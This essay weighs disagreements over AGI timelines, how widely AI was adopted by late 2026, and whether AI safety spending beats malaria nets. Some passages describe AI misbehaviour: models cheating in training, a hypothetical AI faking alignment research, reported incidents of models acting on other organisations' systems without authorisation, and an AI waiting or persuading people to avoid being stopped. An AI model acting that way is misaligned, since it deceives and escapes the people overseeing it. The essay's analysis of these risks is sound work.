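METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. This finding carries some weight because METR's staff saw data that outsiders can't. But it covers one company over a short period, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

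Unreliability could delay AGI even if chips and data are plentiful. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, unless it can notice and correct its errors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says that AI still needs to learn continually from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. He nevertheless expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Someone else could agree with him about what is missing and still expect it to take decades longer to develop.

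### How much weight the past deserves

Many sceptics start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, because new ideas become harder to find. On that record, self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would be very surprising. People who expect it reply that no earlier technology could do research, while a better AI might help to design the next one. The record is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but we can't tell from it how much AI will offset them.

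Forecasters have also mostly moved their dates earlier. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and less than a year later he said two to three. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. If forecasters used evidence well, nobody could predict which way they would move next, so a long run of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that many of them gave the past too much weight. Kokotajlo, however, moved his dates later after he published *AI 2027*, then earlier again in 2026. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

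Ord concludes that everyone should have a broad probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. Informed people disagree, so anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to assume that many equally good judges are wrong. Those judges are usually unsure themselves. When Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach.

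His argument works best when the experts reason independently, and many don't. The people who moved their forecasts to 2027 this November were mostly reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland even use the same model. When their dates for an Automated Coder were two years apart, Lifland, in a comment for the AI Futures Project, attributed much of the difference to intuition. A combined forecast also depends on whose forecasts it includes. A panel of AI company staff would produce a much earlier date than a panel of economists.

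A broad distribution can also change when evidence arrives. Suppose someone shared Ord's 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2029, and thought METR's findings were three times as likely if it comes by then as if it comes later. Their odds would rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, but he too warns against any plan that fails if AGI takes longer.

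## The dispute over how fast and how harmful the effects will be

People can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it should be the top priority. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) compared forecasters who worry about AI with sceptics. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI reaches that level.

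### Whether AI will spread faster than it improves

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimates how long after AGI several other developments would occur.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
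|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could produce a century of technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

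He starts his estimate of how fast AI will spread with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He thinks early AI has spread faster than that in nearly every way. AGI could also act as a company's IT department and install itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer wait, though he notes it has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

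For the second row, he points out that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. However, AI has less to learn from once it passes the best humans. It may also beat an expert in a contest while still making idiotic mistakes, and genius may require eliminating them.

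Because four years is less than ten, Alexander expects that in most cases superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. The medians alone don't prove this, but if the two intervals are unrelated and his probabilities are spread evenly within each range, superhuman AI comes first about two times in three. The intervals are probably related, though, since an AI that became superhuman quickly could also help firms adopt it.

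Whether AI spreads widely before or after it surpasses the best humans matters a great deal. Suppose AGI arrives in 2034 and AI does half of all knowledge work by 2044. If AI doesn't surpass the best humans until 2054, people will have had years of experience with human-level AI in ordinary jobs. Courts will have heard cases about it, insurers will know what tends to go wrong, and regulators will have corrected some early mistakes. If AI surpasses the best humans in 2038, people will have to control it with safeguards they have tried only on weaker systems. AGI arrives in the same year and spreads at the same speed in both cases, but the second gives a much stronger reason to work on it now.

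If AI has to spread before it can do much harm, economic data showing slow adoption are reassuring about nearly everything. If it doesn't, a company could have a superhuman system in its own data centre while most firms surveyed use no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, so it is coherent to accept one set and reject the other.

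Slow adoption might still delay advances in capability. Alexander concedes that inventors usually need many people to tinker with today's technology before they can develop the next generation. If each generation takes over a year to spread, even a brilliant AI couldn't fit a century of progress into one year.

### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Estimates of AI use vary widely between surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several of them, and TechInformed lists the main results: around the end of 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

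All three can be right. In the 18% figure, a bank with 50,000 staff and a café with three each count as one firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32%. The 78% includes everyone at an adopting firm, even people who never use AI.

The best data for tracking change come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% of firms used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Much of the rise came after early May. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that it reached 22% by the end of July.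 Use is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that it rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in early October among firms with at least 250 employees.

Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described adoption as flatlining in November 2025, based on the Bureau's question about using AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, so the two sets of results don't form a continuous series, but use has clearly risen since. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The new wording may partly explain any jump or fall in the next results.

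A gain of about seven percentage points in eleven months is steady growth, but it doesn't show that AI is taking over the work, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the past two weeks. Tran reports that about half of AI-using firms in a February survey appeared not to use AI for any specified task. In a survey of small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

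Company spending shows how unevenly AI is spreading. Inc. Russia reports October figures from Ramp, a financial platform that tracks payments by more than 85,000 US companies. The median company spent $16.32 per employee on AI that month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of these companies provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from the group. So the AI companies' revenue can grow very fast while most of their customers hardly change how they work.

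Ramp's customers also pay for AI more often than other firms do. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September, over twice the Census share. But that figure closely matches Ramp's own, and Ramp's customers use more digital financial tools than most firms.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many more people can have access to an AI feature than use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They argue that AI still seems to be arriving fast because a new feature reaches everyone at once, so everyone has to decide immediately whether to use it, whereas people could put off using the internet until computers and connections got cheaper. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on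 AI Adoption* reports that generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, which is fast but not unprecedented.

Better AI would remove only some of the obstacles to adoption. In August 2026 the New York Fed asked firms in its region why they hadn't adopted AI. More than a third of non-users worried about privacy or security, a similar share about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the skills. Cost was the least common reason. A more capable system might be accurate and need no skilled staff, as Alexander expects, but a law firm may still refuse to let it read clients' files. In *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, Garcia Luna (2026) finds that most non-users think AI doesn't apply to their operations at all. Some will presumably change their minds when AI can do more.

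### What firms have gained from it

The gains so far are much clearer for individual workers than for their employers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of organisations for the consultancy McKinsey. Among those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%, so wider use had not yet brought profits to more firms.

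*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the results, reports that 89% had seen no effect on productivity over three years. The average gain was 0.29%, and the executives expected another 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected none. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* (2026) compares the survey to a Rorschach test, because optimists see adoption rising fast and sceptics see that three years of it achieved almost nothing.

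Programming shows how a large increase in one person's productivity can bring only a small benefit to others. If AI lets a programmer write code four times as fast, colleagues still have to review it, test it and find customers for the product. Anthropic's staff likewise reported a far larger gain in their own productivity than the company made in improving its models. Firms also spend most of their AI money on coding, with engineering teams accounting for 72% of the AI spending whose purpose Ramp could identify in October.

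Tinkoff and colleagues find that the few firms with large gains redesign their work around AI rather than adding it to existing routines. This fits the history of electric factories, and it gives optimists a reason to expect larger gains once other firms do the same.

National figures are harder to interpret. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the increase from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT's release, and the statistics don't separate AI's effect from other causes.

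All this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of today's AI, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because no firm has yet been able to use a system that can do 90% of knowledge work.

### How long until AI far exceeds people

Someone who accepts that AI will spread slowly still has to judge how dangerous it will be. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups differed on four questions: how fast AI will spread, how often it will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

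Some sceptics think AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe damage. Others expect a long tail of tasks to still need people even when AI can do most mental work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on its definition. The concerned forecasters think people will be in danger as soon as AI is much more capable than humans, because less intelligent species, such as large mammals, often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived.

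This year's evidence supports both sides. METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up, which suggests that AI could surpass people sooner than the sceptics expect. Naam's estimates from company data suggest that AI is still reliable only on short tasks in real work.

The 405 years between the two groups' dates may overstate how much they disagree about danger. A commenter on the study pointed out that humans could lose their place as the world's main force by choosing to rely on AI advisers that genuinely serve their interests. Rosenberg and colleagues agreed that their question was highly imperfect. But if the sceptics are even roughly right, people have centuries to solve the other three problems, and AGI is hardly a near-term emergency.

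### How often AI would acquire dangerous goals

Alexander estimates a 50% chance that the first AIs people could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. He lowers this to 20% for the level of safety work he sees now.

He worries that training may easily produce values unlike ours, because values like ours are a tiny fraction of those a mind could have. Many current systems already cheat to get a higher score in training. He also sees reason for hope, because language models have turned out surprisingly friendly and seem to understand human values well. Some research suggests that pushing a model towards good behaviour in one respect tends to improve the rest of its behaviour. Future systems will have been trained both to achieve goals and to behave well, and nobody knows which training will have more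 influence when the two conflict.

Much of the reduction to 20% comes from the hope that AI will help with alignment. Alexander suggests that an AI might not need to be better than the top human researchers to work out how to align other AIs, since a company could run millions of copies of it to do what would be centuries of human work. If that AI arrives before any that is too powerful to stop, it could solve the problem in time.

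An AI system with bad goals might do poor alignment research on purpose. But it would also try to give its successor the same goals, so it would have to do the research properly while showing people a fake version, which is harder to hide than just doing poor work. However, alignment may be more philosophical than the work AI companies usually train their models to do, so AI could become dangerous before it became good at alignment research.

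Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. OpenAI's July incident and the similar ones at Anthropic challenge this view, because the models acted on other organisations' systems without authorisation. The controls failed even though these companies employ some of the world's leading specialists in AI safety.

The incidents do not show that the models wanted power or wished anyone harm. A system might break into a computer only because that helps it finish a test. OpenAI also discovered the incidents and told the public, so people could still respond. The incidents give good reason to stop assuming that AI will stay within the limits its developers set. They give much less reason to stop doubting that AI could end civilisation, because breaking into a company's systems is very far from surviving a determined human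 effort to shut it down.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The sceptics give a lot of weight to the fact that people live all over the world, often in places that are hard to reach, so some would survive almost any attack. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI. The concerned group's median was 32%, so the two groups still disagreed widely about an outcome that some people could survive.

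An AI could outlive us only if it kept the electricity and the data centres running. At present, people mine the materials, make the chips and repair the power lines, so an AI that killed everyone would soon fail too. Alexander accounts for this by requiring that the AI have a plan to survive without us. Such a plan probably depends on robots and automated factories, which is one reason slow adoption could protect us.

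But an AI might not have to kill many people to take control. Alexander thinks the easiest way may be to become so persuasive that people decide not to stop it. The commenter who objected to the 2450 date also thinks most takeovers would leave people alive. In one of his examples, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and end up owning almost everything. He estimates the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI, because the others involve neither extinction nor economic collapse.

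The difficulty of killing everyone is reassuring only to people whose main fear is extinction. Someone who thinks humanity's permanent loss of control would be nearly as bad may rank AGI much higher among near-term issues on the same facts.

### How well society would respond

Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor point to existing protections such as malpractice law, professional codes and rules for medical devices, which discourage doctors from carelessly handing over decisions to AI. An AI company that uses a new model for its own research has far fewer such constraints.

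Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable. He would put the chance of success at 15% if the United States tried to negotiate one today. China has reason to accept because it is behind, but American technology companies lobby hard, and a bad compromise could leave everyone worse off. He also estimates that the risk of doom would be 20 percentage points lower if a company had a strong alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power, rather than a mediocre, rushed one.

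A frightening accident might make governments act, though smaller failures are easy to dismiss as bugs. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the 11 September 2001 attacks or the arrival of COVID. July's incident led to an open letter and new promises from companies, but it frightened the public far less than those events did.

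A warning shot would also require an AI that was capable enough to do serious damage but too erratic or impatient to wait until nobody could stop it. A few years without a warning shot might therefore mean either that AI is safe or that it has become better at waiting. Alexander adds that even a patient AI might act early if it expected its developer to replace it soon, so a long period without one would still be somewhat reassuring.

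### Concentrated power and lost jobs

Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AIs eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits our future, which comes to a higher overall risk of 24%. The other causes he includes are partly misaligned AI, regimes with abhorrent values, and wars or engineered pandemics on the way to superintelligence.

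Alexander doubts that the head of a company could use AI to seize power, because the plot would need help from the alignment team and from security staff whose job is to notice unauthorised changes. He compares it to a hospital director persuading doctors to murder his political enemies through medical errors. A government is more frightening because it already has soldiers and secrecy. Alexander thinks life under an AI-backed dictator would probably still be fine, since a ruler with unlimited wealth and complete security would have little reason to be cruel. That conclusion depends heavily on the character of one person whom nobody could remove.

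There has been little sign of mass unemployment so far. Tran reports that 2% of US employers in the February Census survey had cut jobs because of AI. In the New York Fed's August survey, 4% of service firms had laid people off because of AI. Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* quotes the New York Fed's finding that some firms in its region had cut back hiring, while others had added staff to help them use AI.

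Executives have expected more job cuts than they made. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but about half that share now say it did. This year, 39% predict that it will do so in the next year. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% by 2028, while American employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%.

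Workers' share of income can also fall even if they keep their jobs. Labour's share of US economic output fell to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. The figures don't show how much of that fall, if any, is due to AI. But if AI did move income from workers to company owners, labour's share would be one of the first measures to show it.

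Alexander gives only a 20% chance of an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation. He expects mass unemployment to end fairly soon, either because AI kills everyone or because it creates so much wealth that supporting people costs almost nothing. That estimate therefore depends on superintelligence arriving quickly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it won't, jobs may disappear more slowly, but voters and governments will have to deal with the losses without a sudden increase in wealth.

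AI may cause harms that nobody is forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers did not expect the spread of AI companions or the cases of delusion linked to chatbots that flatter their users.

### The benefits, and the cost of waiting

AI already does some good in mundane ways. In Montana, Tran reports, the state is paying for AI training at rural hospitals and clinics, where help with paperwork could give overworked staff more time for patients. People expect much larger benefits from AGI. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it would look like one to us as well. The difference comes from futures in which people are very happy but have given up things we think are important.

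Delaying AI is also dangerous, because humanity could destroy itself before it has AI that might have helped. For a 30-year pause, Alexander guesses a 5% chance of destruction by bioweapons, 5% by nuclear weapons and 5% by social decline, for a total of 15%, which is close to his 20% chance of doom from AI. He still leans towards a long pause, partly because it could also make dictatorship less likely, and he considers a pause of about five years an easy choice.

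## How values and the effect of extra effort change the ranking

Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be but still rank it differently, because they disagree about whose lives count, what risks are worth taking with donations, and how much good another dollar would do. Putting numbers on these disagreements shows which are large enough to change the ranking.

### A break-even calculation

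A donor has $1 billion and, for now, counts only people alive today. If she spends the money on reducing the risk from AI, then

**expected lives saved = probability of catastrophe × share of that risk removed × 8 billion**

Suppose her money removes a thousandth of the risk. The concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a median forecast of a 20% probability of catastrophe. At that probability, she saves 1.6 million lives in expectation, at $625 each. At the sceptics' median of 0.12%, she saves 9,600 lives in expectation, at about $104,000 each.

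The donor could instead spend her $1 billion on bed nets. *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. At that price, $1 billion would save about 243,000 lives. To match this, spending the money on AI would have to remove 0.015% of the risk for a concerned donor who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and 2.5% for a sceptical donor who puts it at 0.12%.

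The figure for nets is uncertain too. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for the programmes it funded in 2022–2024. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that GiveWell compared neighbouring households across province borders, where only one side had recently received nets, and found fewer infections and child deaths on the side with newer nets. GiveWell credits the grant with only 46 million of the 92 million nets because it thinks other funders would have paid for the rest.

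GiveWell has long worried that nets may save the same high-risk children repeatedly. In the worst case, according to GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*, its programmes save 80% fewer lives than it thought. That would raise the cost of saving a life to about $21,000, still only a fifth of what the sceptical donor would pay through AI work. So doubts about nets are unlikely to change her mind.

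Nobody has measured the thousandth or knows how to. The formula also assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, but the forecasts run to 2100, and many of those people will have died of other causes by then. If the catastrophe came when only half of them were left, AI work would save half as many. Some catastrophes would also leave people alive but permanently powerless, which the formula counts as no loss.

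### Changing one value at a time

The table compares the good done by the AI money with the good done by the nets. Each row after the first changes only one belief.

| What the donor believes | AI work compared with nets, 20% risk | AI work compared with nets, 0.12% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count, and all lives count equally | 6.6 times as good | 1/25 as good |
| Years of life count, not lives | 4.4 times as good | 1/38 as good |
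| Future people count fully, and there may be 100 trillion of them | 82,000 times as good | 490 times as good |
| Future people count, but less by 3% for each year from now | 9.4 times as good | 1/18 as good |
| People dying now count ten times as much | 2/3 as good | 1/250 as good |
| Chances below 1 in 1,000 count for nothing | worthless | worthless |

The second row assumes that a child saved by a net has 60 years left to live and that the average person alive today has 40. This matters much less than the next row.

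### Future people

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates the expected number of future lives. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number is 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is far higher, because people might settle in space or create digital minds.

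They cautiously assume that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If we count only people alive now, that saves an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the price of saving them with bed nets. If we count 100 trillion future people, it saves an expected billion lives at $1 each. At that level of risk reduction, their argument depends on counting future people.

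It also depends on humanity surviving for a long time after AI. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised longtermism, argues that reducing today's risk is worth much less if later centuries are dangerous too. If every century carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, and there would be roughly 100 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion. The sceptical donor's AI money would then save about 120,000 lives, half as many as she could save with nets. Someone who expects AI to be one danger among many should therefore care less about surviving it than someone who expects a safe future afterwards. Advanced AI might make later centuries safer, but relying on that would add another forecast to the argument.

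Greaves and MacAskill also discuss cluelessness, the worry that we can't tell whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. AI safety research could backfire, for instance by making a dangerous product easier to sell. Suppose the concerned donor's grant has a 60% chance of removing a thousandth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a thousandth. The expected benefit is then a fifth of what she hoped for. Saving a life costs about $3,100, still a little less than with nets. If the chances are 55% and 45%, saving a life costs $6,250 and nets are better. So the grant can be better than nets despite a large chance of backfiring, but only if it is noticeably more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it.

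Discounting can reduce the weight of future lives even faster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a rate of 3% a year in its main scenario. At that rate, a life in 50 years counts for 23% of a life today, and a life in 100 years for 5%. Even if humanity were certain to last forever, with ten billion lives in each century, all future lives would count for about 3.4 billion lives today, fewer than half the people now alive. At 1%, they would count for about ten billion.

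Economists have a good reason to discount future money, since people will probably be richer and an extra dollar will help them less. That reason doesn't make a death in 2126 matter less than a death now. It's also reasonable to discount for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit, but the estimate of 100 trillion already allows for a 99.9% chance that humanity dies out early. A high discount rate on lives therefore needs a moral argument.

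### Animals

Someone who values animal welfare has a third option, a campaign to free hens from cages. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar spent on the campaign keeps ten hens out of cages for a year, so $1 billion buys ten billion cage-free years. If each of those is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, the campaign does as much good as 100 million healthy years, compared with about 15 million from the nets and 64 million from the AI money at 20% risk. If a cage-free year is worth only a thousandth of a healthy human year, the campaign's total falls to 10 million and it ranks last.

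Biologists can find out more about what hens feel, but a donor still has to decide how much weight to give those feelings.

Concern for animals also complicates the case for AI work. If humanity survives, it may keep farming tens of billions of animals a year, or it may use AI to replace meat with something better. A person who thinks most farmed animals have terrible lives has to ask which is more likely before counting human survival as purely good.

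### Risk, tiny chances and people in front of us

Risk aversion can support giving to AI work or to malaria prevention, depending on which risk the donor wants to avoid. If she is averse to terrible outcomes for the world, she should pay extra to avoid the worst of them, which favors AI work because human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be. She should prefer malaria nets if she is averse to her gift making no difference.

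At 20% risk, the chance that her $1 billion makes the difference between survival and catastrophe is 1 in 5,000. At 0.12%, it is about 1 in 830,000. Spending the money on reducing the risk will almost certainly change nothing, whereas spending it on nets would almost certainly save many children. A donor who has watched many clever plans fail may reasonably distrust estimates that depend on rare successes. Some people think it is self-indulgent to care about the odds of making a difference, since the children and the eight billion don't care who saves them, but that objection doesn't apply to a worry about evidence.

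A donor could go further and ignore all chances below some threshold, as in the last row of the table. This protects her from anyone who promises a huge reward with a tiny probability, but it gives strange results when many people act. If a hundred donors each removed a thousandth of a 20% risk, they would bring it down to about 18%. Almost everyone would call that a great achievement, yet none of the donors would have given if they had applied the threshold to their own gifts. To use the rule sensibly, a donor has to decide whether it applies to her gift alone or to everything people are doing about the problem.

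The opposite policy, weighting each moral view by its probability and maximising the total, is just as hard to accept. Suppose the sceptical donor gives only a 1% chance to the view that all 100 trillion future people count fully. AI work still comes out about five times as good as nets, so a view she nearly rejects decides where all her money goes. Some people instead divide their budget between moral views according to how plausible they find each one. She would then give 1% to work on the far future and decide about the rest on other grounds. This is less tidy than maximising one total, but it prevents a single large number from determining the whole budget.

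People may also owe more to those who are suffering now, especially if they helped cause the suffering or can easily stop it. In the 20% case, AI work is 6.6 times as good as nets, so a donor who gives seven times as much weight to a child with malaria as to a possible victim of AI should buy nets. Many people who feel this duty wouldn't express it as a weight, because a company can't make up for wronging a job applicant by saving a larger number of strangers.

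### What a government could justify without longtermism

A government that took the figure of 100 trillion literally might impose heavy burdens on its own citizens for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that this is why democracies can't base policy on the longtermist argument. It adds that they don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

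The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

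How much a country should spend depends on whether the spending works. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade if the country places no value on future people, or 29.5% if it also cares about as many future people as are alive today.

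Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, notes that even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

The condition for spending nothing is simple. As a close approximation, it is best to spend nothing if

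**share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate × years of spending × value of the lives at stake < 1**

The last term is the expected loss of life that spending could prevent, measured in years of GDP. In the main case it is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the spending is well worth it. But this term is proportional to the risk. If the risk is 0.12%, as Rosenberg's sceptics think, the product falls to 0.36 and the best amount to spend is zero. Even this comparison favours AI spending, because the sceptics' figure covers the rest of the century and Jones's covers a decade. His estimate is therefore a strong argument against the view that a 1% risk is too small to bother with, but not against the view that the risk is far below 1%.

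Jones also doesn't show that AI should come before malaria. Jones compares AI safety with American consumption, not with malaria nets, which would save about 2,400 lives for $10 million. A government that spends mostly on its own citizens may never have to choose between AI safety and nets, but a philanthropist does, so the two can agree with everything Jones writes and still spend their next dollar differently.

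His main case is even more awkward for the break-even calculation. It assumes that half the risk can be removed, and that spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only half of that. The first $1 billion would then remove about one part in 90,000 of the total risk. At 20% risk, saving a life would cost about $56,000, and nets would be far cheaper. Jones took this value for effectiveness from the middle of a wide range, not from the record of any safety project, so it's no more reliable than the thousandth used above. The two plausible-looking guesses differ by a factor of 90, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking at 20% risk.

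Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by calculating what people would pay each year to live in a future where AI brings certain abundance instead of one where AI is dangerous. Even at the lowest risk that AI experts give, people would pay at least 10% of their consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is colossal. But their figure is the value of removing the danger completely, which nobody can offer. A patient who would give half his savings for a certain cure might give nothing for a drug that probably doesn't work.

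### What another dollar or another person adds

Evidence about real projects would help more than better models, but there is little of it. Nobody knows how much even California's reporting law or the admission of outside evaluators lowers the risk.

Estimates of neglectedness are rough as well. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that US spending would have to grow more than a thousandfold to reach the level Jones recommends. The low end of that recommendation is about $290 billion a year, which implies that the United States spends less than $290 million a year. The post is pseudonymous and was written with the help of AI, and the total depends heavily on whether one counts what companies spend to make their own products behave as intended. The estimate suggests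 only that spending is small compared with what Jones thinks is justified.

Rodriguez's remark that serious money is waiting for good projects suggests that, even in a field this small, another donor would add less than these totals imply and another capable researcher or manager would add more. A donor might still help by paying to train people, if they finish in time to be useful.

The political attention of 2026 could raise or lower the value of extra work. Suppose the number of specialists grows from 1,000 to 5,000. One more person would then increase total effort by 0.02% instead of 0.1%, so the value of joining would fall by four fifths if nothing else changed. But attention also makes some work easier. If ministers who once refused meetings are now writing laws, the same percentage increase in effort may achieve five times as much, which would offset the fall.

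Growing attention to AI's dangers probably makes some kinds of extra work more valuable and others less. Someone who planned a career persuading people that AI could be dangerous has less to add now that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have signed a letter warning of it. But governments and companies have also made promises that somebody has to carry out, so people who can test models for dangerous behaviour or draft rules that companies can't easily evade may have more to add. Attention can also bring opponents, and if every new campaigner for regulation meets a new lobbyist against it, the field grows without getting more done.

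Little of this attention turns directly into research. Speeches about superintelligence don't train anyone to work out whether a model is deceiving its developers. So the attention in 2026 is better evidence that advocacy has become crowded than that AI safety as a whole has.

The alternative should also become less cost-effective as growing funding gradually uses up the cheapest ways of saving lives. Coefficient Giving (2026), though a major funder of AI safety, contributed $212 million to the Congo grant, which it also calls its largest ever. GiveWell expects its own grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year and hopes to grow to several times that. It rates the Congo grant as about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but accepts grants rated at only 6 times. If that difference reflects the cost of saving a life, the least cost-effective programme it would fund saves one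 for about $11,000.

A donor who gives after the best programmes are full should therefore compare AI work with saving a life for $11,000. AI work then breaks even if it removes 0.006% of the risk for a donor who puts that risk at 20%, or just under 1% of it for a sceptical donor who puts it at 0.12%. These reductions are smaller than those needed to match the Congo grant, but the sceptical donor's money would still have to remove almost ten times as much of the risk as originally assumed.

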